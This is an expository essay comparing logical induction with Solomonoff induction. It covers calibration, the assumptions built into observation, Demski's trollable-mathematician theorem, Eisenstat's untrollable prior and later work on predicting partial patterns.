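A stronger version of the theorem covers some sequences in which the proportion of truths never converges. One example is the ever larger clusters of sentences whose truth depends on digits of pi. If those digits are hard to predict, a logical inductor's credence in the sentences still approaches 0.5. The stronger version considers only selections that leave enough time between picks for earlier sentences to be settled. It also allows the right credence to vary from day to day instead of staying fixed at a value such as 0.1.

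The calibration results apply to sequences with more structure, and they also assume nothing about what produces the pattern of truths. M's loss bound holds without realisability too, but it limits only the total loss and does not rule out predictions that are too high or too low on average.

Solomonoff's theory directly handles tosses of a real coin with bias p, but logical induction needs an extension to do so. If the tosses decided which sentences were true, the sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom with frequency p. But a program must be able to list the theory's axioms, and no program can list the results of random tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could give the market a random bit each day, but they don't develop this version.

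### Is the comparison fair?

Counting computability in favour of logical induction may seem unfair, since both methods have computable and uncomputable versions. If we limit the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture, a computer can calculate its predictions, though slowly. If we remove the time limit on traders, then for any program that computes prices, some trader can exploit them.

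Suppose a program did compute such prices. A trader with unlimited time could run that program in advance and find out whether the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" will be true. It could then buy if the sentence will be true and sell if it will be false, gaining at least 50 cents a share every time. The continuity rule would not stop the trader, because its order would depend on its own calculation and not on the market's quoted price.

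The market would not become trivial if traders had unlimited time, because prices could still take time to reach their final values. The criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so even a trader who knew every theorem could make a finite profit while the prices adjusted. Prices that started at their final values and never moved would fail the criterion, since even a polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

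A fair comparison therefore has to allow both methods the same resources. M and P∞ are both uncomputable, and both keep up with every computable predictor. P∞ also gives positive probability to some sets of sequences to which M gives zero probability, such as the completions of Peano arithmetic. M's error bounds are more informative because they contain no unknown constant c.

A mixture of polynomial-time predictors, weighted by program length, is the counterpart of a logical inductor's daily credences. Solomonoff's domination argument also applies to this mixture. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight 2^(−100) by at most 100 bits, on any sequence and after any number of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove nothing this precise about daily credences. So the mixture has the stronger guarantee when the predictor sees each bit before predicting the next.

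## Which assumptions about observation does logical induction drop, and which does it keep?

Predicting each bit from the bits before it is Solomonoff's own task. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski argues that the task itself assumes too much about how information reaches a reasoner. He lists three assumptions:

1. Each observation settles one of a fixed set of variables, such as the nth bit.
2. The observations come in a fixed order.
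3. The accuracy of a credence matters only at the moment of observation.

He says that radical probabilism, in the form of logical induction, is the only way he knows to get benefits like those of Solomonoff induction without any of these assumptions.

### Learning about combinations

Suppose someone thinks that two bits are equally likely to be 11, 10, 01 or 00. She then learns that the first bit is 1 or the second bit is 0, which rules out only 01. The first bit is 1 in two of the three remaining pairs, so her credence that it is 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she still doesn't know either bit.

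We could condition Solomonoff's M on the same statement by setting aside every sequence that begins with 01. But his error bounds apply only when the predictor has seen every earlier bit, so they don't cover predictions from partial information like this. We could instead encode the statement in bits and add them to the sequence, but M would then have to learn from later bits how the statement relates to the first two.

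A logical inductor's list can contain any sentence of its language, including "A or B" when neither A nor B is on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues show how such a sentence affects prices. Suppose a share in A costs $0.20 and a share in B costs $0.30, and a trader buys ten of each for $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least $10, even if the list never settles either one. If the prices stayed this low, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

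For the two bits, this means that the limit credences in "the first bit is 1" and "the second bit is 0" must add up to at least 1. The sum must be more than 1, because both sentences could be true and a logical inductor gives that possibility a positive limit credence. So credences of 1/2 and 1/2 fail, while 2/3 and 2/3 are acceptable, as are 0.9 and 0.3. The criterion requires the credences to be consistent with the new information, but not to match the exact values that conditioning gives.

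A Bayesian's credences can also keep changing forever if she learns "or" statements. Suppose she starts with credence 1/2 in A and in each of the independent claims B1, B2, B3 and so on. Learning "A or B1" doubles her odds on A, because the statement is certain if A is true and has probability 1/2 otherwise. Learning "not-A or B2" then halves her odds. If she keeps learning these two kinds of statement alternately, each with a new B claim, her credence in A swings between 1/2 and 2/3 forever. All the statements she learns are true if every B claim is true.

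According to Demski, no computable prior guarantees convergence when observations can include combinations like these, though he warns that the theorem has many caveats. She could avoid the problem by conditioning on both the truth of the statements and the order in which she learned them, but he suspects any such solution will be either "really dumb" or uncomputable. A logical inductor's credence in A converges no matter which sentences the list contains, as long as they are consistent.

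Logical induction only partly drops the first assumption. The list may contain any combination of the atomic sentences, but someone has to choose the language, and therefore those sentences, in advance.

### Observations in any order

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the deductive process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. Sentences enter the database in no fixed order. A short sentence may need a very long proof, and so enter after many more complicated ones. Some sentences never enter, because nobody can prove or refute them.

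*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, whatever order its sentences come in. The paper's theorems about convergence, coherence and learning therefore hold for every order. The order may still affect the credences on a particular day, and it can delay the feedback a reasoner needs to correct a bias.

Demski gives an example in which the order the bits arrive in causes trouble for Solomonoff induction. We number the sentences of arithmetic and run a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. When it proves the nth sentence, we learn that the nth bit is 1, and when it refutes the sentence, we learn that the bit is 0. We might learn the 40th bit first, then the 3rd, then the 712th. We never learn the bits for sentences that the prover cannot settle.

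Suppose we condition M on each report. Before each new report, we learn which bit it will be about, and we then note the probability M assigned to the value the prover reports. The product of these probabilities is M's total probability for all the sequences that agree with the reports so far. This total falls towards 0 for the same reason that M assigns probability 0 to the completions of Peano arithmetic. When it reaches one in a million, M's total log loss is about 20 bits, and the loss grows without limit.

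A second copy of the prover, run slightly faster, finishes each proof just before the report arrives, so it can give the correct value probability 1 every time and incur no loss. The gap between M's loss and that of this computable predictor therefore grows without limit. If the bits arrived in order, M's loss would exceed the predictor's by at most a fixed number of bits. That bound doesn't apply here because it covers only complete initial segments of a sequence, and these reports leave gaps.

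Demski concludes that Solomonoff induction will do poorly on this task. That may be too strong, because a predictor's total loss can grow without limit even while its individual errors shrink, if they shrink slowly enough.

A logical inductor's limit beliefs avoid the problem. We can write down the conjunction of the first n reports for every n, and these conjunctions are consistent with one another. Uniform non-dogmatism therefore guarantees that their limit credences are all at least some positive number ε. If ε is 0.001, someone who predicted the reports from the limit beliefs would lose at most about 10 bits in total.

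We could also make M work by giving it the prover's reports as a text, such as "bit 40 is 1, bit 3 is 0", in the order they arrive. A short program prints this text, so M would soon predict it almost perfectly. But this brings back the second assumption, since the text has a fixed order.

### Being right early

The faster prover does perfectly if we score only the credences it has when the reports arrive. Before that, it may have no idea what the answers are. Suppose that the slower prover proves a sentence on day 1,000, and compare the faster prover with a reasoner who notices that similar sentences have usually turned out to be true:

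| | Credence on day 10 | Credence on day 100 | Credence on day 999 | Log loss when the report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster prover | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Reasoner who notices the pattern | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

The faster prover gets the better sequential score, but the other reasoner would have given a better answer on day 500. Demski says we want to reach the right conclusion as early as possible, and in some sense by a rational path.

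Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate early learning with two mathematicians. Srinivasa Ramanujan produced many results without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy tried to verify them. After enough of these claims had proved true, Hardy could reasonably trust a new one long before he could prove it. If he had waited for a proof, like the faster prover, a trader could have exploited him.

The theorems about consistency give another example. A theory is inconsistent if one can prove a contradiction from it. Someone who assumed that every theory was consistent until she found a contradiction would eventually be right about every inconsistent theory, but she might be wrong for a very long time, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be enormous. Suppose a fast program writes down one inconsistent theory a day. A logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent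 approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

For any one consistent theory, the inductor also becomes confident that there is no short proof of a contradiction, so it isn't suspicious of theories in general. "Short" can mean any length that a program can calculate from n, however fast that length grows.

### A score for every moment

We might reward early accuracy by adding up the log loss of every credence on every day. Demski says this "does not seem very useful" but doesn't explain why, though reasons aren't hard to find.

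Solomonoff's loss bound depends on scoring each bit only once. If we score the same credence every day, the total loss no longer corresponds to the probability of any sequence, and domination doesn't limit it.

The total would also depend mainly on how long the answers take to arrive. A reasoner who has credence 0.5 in one sentence for a million days loses a million bits, even if nobody could have found a better credence in that time. A reasoner who has credence 0.01 in each of a thousand true sentences for one day loses only about 6,600 bits. Some sentences never get an answer, so we couldn't score them. We would also have to decide how to weight the infinitely many sentences to be scored each day.

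Traders provide a different way to judge credences at all times. A trader can buy a share on day 3 even if the list won't settle the sentence until day 10,000, and sell the share on day 50 if the price has risen. A bad credence can therefore lose money on any day, so nobody has to choose which day counts. Holding a credence of 0.5 for a million days is acceptable by this standard unless a fast trader could have found a pattern that the reasoner missed. The test also covers sentences that the list never settles, because a trader can profit from their relations to other sentences, as in the example with "A or B".

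The logical induction criterion is a cruder score than log loss, which can compare two predictors after any number of bits. The criterion only separates reasoners that some trader can exploit in the long run from those that no trader can. Two logical inductors could both satisfy it even if one learned a pattern in a week and the other took a million years.

Log loss is also connected to data compression. If a predictor gives a message a probability of 1/8, a code can represent it in 3 bits, so better predictions allow shorter codes. Demski knows of no interesting extension of information theory to credences that change as a person thinks. We can record how much information the person has at each time, but this doesn't lead to a theory of communication or compression. Even setting aside changes due to thinking, he finds it hard to explain the law P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) intuitively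 in terms of information.

Demski admits that these points are less closely connected with radical probabilism than the rest of his essay. A classical Bayesian can already condition on any propositions she has credences in, and in any order. He nearly included assumptions like these in his definition of classical Bayesianism, but chose a more general one. The first two assumptions therefore belong to Solomonoff's task, and one can reject them without accepting Jeffrey's view. The third is more relevant to Jeffrey, because someone who wants to be right early has to improve her credences by thinking between observations, which classical Bayesianism doesn't allow.

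### Certainty and permanence

Logical induction keeps an important part of the classical view of observation. The sentences on the list are much like a classical Bayesian's observations, except that the reasoner may take time to become fully certain of them.

The list is also permanent, since each day's list contains all the earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory adds "this sample contains lead" and then discovers that its instrument was faulty. It cannot remove the sentence, and if it adds "this sample does not contain lead", no world is consistent with the list. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no trader can then exploit the market, because from that day on there are no worlds in which to value its trades. Any prices would satisfy the criterion, even 0 for every sentence. Their theorems about good reasoning therefore assume that the list is consistent.

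The laboratory could instead add "the instrument reported lead" and let the inductor learn how reliable the reports are. Classical Bayesians usually handle uncertain evidence this way, but Jeffrey's objection applies here too, because people often cannot put what they observed into words. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light cannot add "the cloth is red" to the list with a weight of 0.8, or add a likelihood ratio of 4:1.

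In logical induction, uncertain evidence can come from calculation instead. Demski's example is a quick test that shows a number to be very probably prime. A reasoner who runs the test should move to a high credence that is still below 1, and then decide what else to change. A trader could run the same test and buy shares in "this number is prime" whenever they cost less than $0.99. The price would rise without any new sentence being added to the list. Demski acknowledges that this isn't uncertain evidence in exactly Jeffrey's sense.

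### Conditional credences

The deductive process is computable by definition, so a program must be able to produce the whole list. This assumption suits proofs, but no program can be expected to print the results of future coin tosses. In this respect, logical induction assumes more than Solomonoff induction does, since M's loss bound holds for every sequence of bits, whatever produced it.

One way to bring in observations is to leave the list alone and condition the credences on the data. The conditional credence in H given E is the price of "H and E" divided by the price of E, capped at 1. If the price of E is 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional credence to 1 for convenience. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor's credences for every day on E produces a logical inductor for the original theory with E added.

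The proof uses a bet like the one in Lewis's argument for conditioning. Suppose a share in E costs $0.50 and a share in "H and E" costs $0.40, so the conditional credence in H given E is 0.80. A trader buys one share in "H and E" and sells 0.8 of a share in E. Each trade is worth $0.40, so together they cost nothing.

| World | Share in "H and E" pays | Trader owes on E | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
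| E false | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| E true, H true | $1 | $0.80 | +$0.20 |
| E true, H false | $0 | $0.80 | −$0.80 |

If E is true, the result is the same as buying a share in H for $0.80, and if E is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. So if some trader could exploit the conditional credences, another could copy it with bets like these and exploit the original credences. No trader can exploit the original credences, so none can exploit the conditional ones.

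The theorem also allows the evidence to grow. If a fast program can list a sequence of sentences that are consistent with the theory and with one another, we can condition each day's credences on one more of them, and the result is a logical inductor for the theory with all of them added. We could therefore start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one at a time.

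This result doesn't cover random data, because no fast program can generate them. The proof also requires the credence in all the evidence so far to stay above some positive number. If the evidence is a record of fair coin tosses, this credence will almost surely approach 0, because even someone who knew the coin was fair would give a particular record of n tosses a probability of only 2^(−n). The conditional credences may still be good, but this argument doesn't prove it.

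We can still condition on a single sentence that records, say, the first thousand tosses. The first part of the theorem then applies, but its guarantees are about the inductor's beliefs as it keeps computing with those same thousand tosses. They don't cover how well it will predict the next toss. The limit beliefs have a guarantee for data from any source, because they dominate M, but no computer can calculate them.

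Even when we use conditional credences to bring in data, the reasoner doesn't update only by conditioning. Suppose that on Monday the reasoner's credence in rain, conditional on the weather records so far, is 0.6. On Tuesday the same conditional credence may be 0.5, even if no new records have arrived, because the prices have changed overnight.

### Other ways to supply feedback

We could also relax the definition of the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework needs only a set of atomic events, a language for combining them, and a process that asserts things such as "a and not b" over time, so the sentences don't have to be about mathematics. The atomic events could be bits in a webcam image, or a mix of webcam bits and mathematical sentences, so that the inductor would learn about both together. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the details to future work.

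The logical induction algorithm could apparently take its list of sentences from a camera and still find prices that no fast trader can exploit, because it uses only the part of the list that has appeared so far. But several proofs in "Logical Induction" use traders that check whether the list has settled a sentence by running the program that produces the list. No such program produces a camera's future images, so the traders would need access to the images, and the proofs would then have to be rechecked.

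Demski suggests a more general kind of feedback. A classical Bayesian designing an agent gives it sensors and treats their readings as its observations. A radical probabilist can likewise choose what feedback the agent uses to improve its beliefs. In a later exchange with a reader, Demski's fictional Jeffrey proposes that a teacher could supply virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract advice about how to think about a problem. Jeffrey thinks this may be important for AI safety, and Demski's imaginary Bayesian agrees that it seems a useful way to train a system.

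Logical induction, as Garrabrant and colleagues define it, allows only part of this. Someone could put a teacher's verdict on the list if the language can express it and a program could produce all the verdicts. The verdict would be permanent, and the inductor's probability for it would converge to 1. If the teacher says only that the evidence favours a claim by 3:1, the definition provides no direct way to enter that ratio.

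## Could a Bayesian get the same benefits while still updating by conditioning?

In 2020, Demski claimed only that he knew of no other way to get these benefits, so one counterexample would settle the matter against him. The imaginary Bayesian in *Radical Probabilism* concedes most of the argument but still hopes for a fully Bayesian treatment of uncertainty about logic.

### Hidden evidence

The easiest defence of conditioning is that everyone does it, although we can't always see what they condition on. Suppose your roommate announces his credences, but you can't see his phone. Over breakfast his credence in rain goes from 0.5 to 0.8. He may have read a forecast, so you don't conclude that he is irrational. Conditioning on a message four times as probable before a wet day as before a dry one would produce exactly this change.

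We can extend this to any foreseen changes in credence that satisfy the martingale property. Suppose that last night your roommate thought he was equally likely to wake up with credence 0.8 or 0.2 in rain. We can invent a signal that is "high" with probability 0.8 if it will rain and 0.2 if it won't, and is otherwise "low". Conditioning on this signal takes him to 0.8 or 0.2, each with probability 1/2. If he had instead expected 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, no signal would produce those credences, because they average 0.6 and conditioning has to keep the average at last night's credence of 0.5.

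So hidden evidence accounts for the martingale property but guarantees little else. Suppose your roommate's credence that the landlord will ever sell the building alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 every day. A hidden message with a likelihood ratio of 16:1, for or against a sale, could explain each change. If he were conditioning on such messages, he would have given probability 0 to the swings continuing forever, but you can't rule out hidden evidence after any finite number of them. Similarly, if he announces a 0.8 probability of rain every morning and it rains on half the days, you can always suppose that his messages were misleading. Demski also points out that conditioning on a hidden channel does not by itself imply convergence or calibration.

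Radical probabilism is a generalisation of Bayesianism, so it can't by itself have guarantees that Bayesianism lacks. The guarantees come from an extra requirement, the logical induction criterion. Giving up conditioning allows this requirement but doesn't provide the guarantees. A Bayesian can therefore look for an extra requirement to place on her prior.

Another reader suggested adding a "Socratic" hypothesis that stands for "I don't know" and gains credence when its rivals predict badly. For coin tosses, it could give each result probability 1/2. This would have helped the woman who was sure that a fair coin was biased. It would not help much with Jeffrey's coin, whose runs of heads and tails grow fivefold, because the hypothesis would keep assigning probability 1/2 and lose one bit on every toss, despite the pattern.

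### Misleading proofs

Suppose a Bayesian has a computable prior over the sentences of arithmetic and conditions on each theorem when somebody proves it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski showed that someone who chooses which theorems the Bayesian sees can push her credence in an unsettled sentence up and down forever without telling her anything false.

The simplest version of the theorem is mostly Garrabrant's. It assumes that a program can compute her credences, that they obey the laws of probability for "not", "and", "or" and the other connectives, and that she gives no theorem credence 0. Take any sentence x to which she gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1. To lower that credence, the troll finds a theorem t that she thinks at most 50 per cent likely if x is true, and proves "x implies t" to her. In this example, she gives t a credence of 0.4 given x:

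| | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| x and not-t | 0.30 | 0 |
| not-x | 0.50 | 0.714 |

A proof that x implies t rules out the case where x is true and t is false, but no case where x is false. It is still not evidence against x, because t is a theorem and every statement implies a theorem.

A suitable t always exists. Otherwise, her credence given x would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes. A program could then use her credences to separate theorems from refutable sentences while always giving an answer for any sentence, and no such program exists.

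Each of these proofs at least halves her odds on x, so ten of them lower her credence from 0.5 to below 0.001. To raise her credence, the troll finds a refutable sentence c that she thinks is at least 50 per cent likely if x is false, and proves "c implies x". Her credences still meet the theorem's conditions after each update, so if x can be neither proved nor refuted in arithmetic, he can keep alternating the two kinds of proof forever.

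Demski compares this with learning the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

The troll can use the same method on a sentence that the Bayesian will eventually see refuted, and make her almost certain of it in the meantime, so the problem extends beyond sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. Demski worries less about trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary orders of proof have this effect. Demski called the theorem "concerning but not yet totally damning", and hoped some prior might converge whenever finding the misleading order took less computing power than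 the Bayesian had.

He had originally wanted a Bayesian to condition on "t is provable" instead of on t itself, so that she would respond to each proof in a way her earlier self would endorse. But he showed that a troll can manipulate her credences in many sentences under this rule too. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), he called the formal condition behind the rule a "highly questionable" model of bounded rationality.

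The theorem applies only to computable priors. A Bayesian could escape it by adopting a logical inductor's limit beliefs, P∞, as her prior. She would already be certain of every theorem, so the troll's proofs would not change her beliefs. She could also condition on any combination of sentences that the theory doesn't settle. If a program can list these sentences, and they are consistent with the theory and one another, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the joint probability of those she has learned so far above some positive number ε. Her credence in A is the ratio of two probabilities that never rise, and the denominator stays above ε, so the ratio converges to the same limit whatever order the sentences come in.

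A Bayesian can drop two of the three assumptions about observation, that the variables are fixed and that the order is fixed, if her prior is P∞, the limit of a logical inductor's beliefs. This doesn't help a real reasoner, who can't compute P∞ and has to learn arithmetic by thinking.

### Conditioning on the order of proofs

The troll succeeds because the Bayesian conditions on what the troll proves but ignores that the troll chose to prove it. If someone shows you balls from a pit, the conclusions you should draw about the colours depend on whether they picked the balls at random. Sam Eisenstat used this idea to construct a computable prior that nobody can troll, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

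Eisenstat's prior treats the proofs as an infinite sequence of random draws:

1. Choose a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Draw a sentence from μ. If the connectives alone show that it contradicts the sentences already drawn, discard it and draw again.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever. The prior credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in the sequence.

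When somebody proves a sentence, the Bayesian conditions on a proposition such as "the 12th sentence in the sequence is 'x implies t'". While x remains unsettled, the next sentence has probability at least μ(x) of being x and at least μ(not-x) of being not-x. Her credence in x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not-x), whatever the troll proves. If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.05, he can't push her credence below 0.05 or above 0.95.

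Her credences also converge. Some finite set of unsettled sentences is large enough that x or not-x will very probably appear before any unsettled sentence outside it. After some day, proofs reveal no new relations among the sentences in this set. Later proofs can still relate x to sentences outside the set, but these barely affect her credence in x, because x or not-x will probably appear first. The limit depends only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. If she hears every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a coherent distribution over the theory's completions.

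This shows that a computable Bayesian can be safe from trolls, though the bounds are loose for most sentences. Because the probabilities in μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more under μ. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's cartoon version of the result, pointed out that the bounds therefore allow almost every sentence to swing between 0.01 and 0.99. The swings must eventually die down, but there may be a great many before they do.

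The prior also treats every sentence as a random draw from a fixed distribution μ, so she expects the next one to be a random draw even after the troll has shown her a long run of carefully selected theorems. She is also certain that, for every sentence, either it or its negation will eventually appear, which is false if she only ever hears theorems. Demski's cartoon still describes logical induction as "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

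Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) shows that it is hard for a Bayesian to learn how the speaker chooses what to say. No program can compute all the credences of a listener who meets three conditions. She gives some probability to the speaker's going through each consistent list of sentences that a program could print, she is certain that whatever he says is true, and her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.

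The same kind of argument as before shows that no program can compute the listener's credences. Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order. The listener gave this list positive probability, so her credence that he will complete it approaches 1 as he continues to follow it. Once that credence passes 1/2, her credence is above 1/2 in every theorem and below 1/2 in every refutable sentence. A program that computed her credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

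The speaker in this example can be easy to predict, since a short program can print what he will say. The hard part is working out what his statements imply about everything else. Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem by failing the first condition. It gives probability 0 to every particular infinite list, so a Bayesian who uses it can never come to believe that a speaker is following one.

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to add learning to Eisenstat's prior. The new prior also draws programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects sequences of sentences within a time limit. It discards any program that rejects what has already been proved. When the remaining programs disagree about whether S or not-S should come next, it picks one of the two at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the programs favoring it.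 Programs that fit the actual theorems should survive and gain influence.

Appel argued informally that the prior would learn every such rule it could check in time, but soon found a gap. A rule can accept every sentence so far and later reject both S and not-S, so the prior may come to assign high probability to a good rule ceasing to apply. Appel also doubted that the prior could handle sequence prediction. Its credences can be computed only if S or not-S turns up within a known time, but a good predictor may assign high probability to neither turning up for an astronomically long time.

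### Patterns in part of a sequence

Other researchers have kept Solomonoff's task of predicting bits in order, and asked whether his method can learn a pattern that covers only some of them. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The pattern in the even bits is easy to learn, but Solomonoff's error bound doesn't apply because no computable process generates the whole sequence.

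The practical motivation is classification. For example, a program that reads handwriting receives an image, predicts which letter it shows, and is then given the correct letter. The rule connecting images with letters may be simple even if the process that produces the images is complex.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that M learns every computable pattern of this kind if it is rescaled so that its predictions for 0 and 1 add up to 1. If a program either abstains or correctly predicts the next bit at every step, and it makes infinitely many predictions, then the probabilities that rescaled M gives to the bits the program predicts approach 1.

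The proof compares M with the programs that print a wrong even bit. We can use the rule to find each program's first mistake and stop the program there, which turns it into a program that marks its own ending. As a string gets longer, the total weight of such programs for that string becomes negligible compared with M's weight for it, so the wrong bits end up with almost no probability.

Lattimore and colleagues showed that rescaling matters by constructing a sequence with repeated bits on which the predictions of unscaled M do not converge to 1. On this sequence, M repeatedly loses probability to programs that stop printing. It still gives the correct even bit a probability above some fixed positive number, so one could use it to guess that bit correctly.

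The theorem covers only rules that are always right. It was an open question whether rescaled M also learns rules such as "each even bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9", and how fast it learns them. The theorem also doesn't cover predictions of bits that are still some way off. Given a long enough series of pairs like bits 100 and 200, where the two bits are certain to be equal, rescaled M will learn to predict the second bit after seeing the first. But nobody has shown that it gives both bits the same probability before seeing the first, as someone who wants to be right early would require.

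Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) deals with noisy patterns more generally. An incomplete model describes some features of the data and leaves the rest open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. For example, the model "each even bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9" contains every distribution that has this feature, however the odd bits behave.

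For each model, Kosoy defines gamblers who bet against a forecast when it is too far from every distribution in the model. If the true distribution belongs to the model, these bets have a positive expected return. The forecaster chooses its forecasts so that no gambler in a large collection can make unlimited gains, and in that case its forecasts must approach the model. The forecasts cover the whole future sequence, including relations between bits that have not yet arrived.

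This gives guarantees without realisability, but it does so by balancing bets, so it supports the approach behind logical induction more than it supports conditioning. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) moves further from conditioning. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each efficiently computable hypothesis consists of recommended actions and promised rewards. The agent has to test every hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommended actions earn the promised rewards. Such an agent learns to value a bet on hard-to-predict digits of pi at its expected reward, without needing credences in all the sentences of arithmetic.

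### A Bayesian who can correct herself

The closest thing to a Bayesian success is the predictor in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026). It conditions on the bits so far and has access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the oracle themselves. The predictor dominates every hypothesis in its class, as M does, but unlike M, it belongs to a class that also contains any hypothesis a program could construct from the predictor's own forecasts.

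Kusum uses this to compare the predictor with a rule that covers only the even bits. The comparison uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd ones, so any difference in their total losses comes from the even bits. By domination, the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most the length of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. If this bound is 100 bits and the rule is always right, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most 100 bits, and the probabilities it gives to the actual even bits fall short of 1 by at most 69.3 in total.

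Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a bound of this form for rescaled M. The argument doesn't work for M because a hypothesis that copies M's predictions isn't guaranteed to be in M's mixture. We can only approximate those predictions, without knowing how close we are. Kusum's method also covers noisy rules and models that specify only a range for each probability.

Domination also ensures calibration on every sequence. Suppose the predictor keeps giving probability 0.8 to bits that turn out to be 1 only half the time. A rival hypothesis could replace these forecasts with 0.5 and copy all the others. Because it can only approximate the predictor's forecasts, it would phase the change in gradually around 0.8. The rival would gain about 0.32 bits on the predictor each time, on average, and so lead by 100 bits after about 310 such forecasts. If domination limits the lead to 100 bits, the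 predictor could not go on making this error for much longer. The woman with the biased-coin hypotheses stayed badly calibrated because her prior contained no such correction to her own forecasts, not because she updated by conditioning.

But by Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can dominate every correction a program could make to it. The reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by giving random answers, much as logical induction avoids it with the continuity rule. Some reflective oracles are the limit of a computable process, but no program can supply their answers on demand. Kusum's predictor also still receives its bits in a fixed order.
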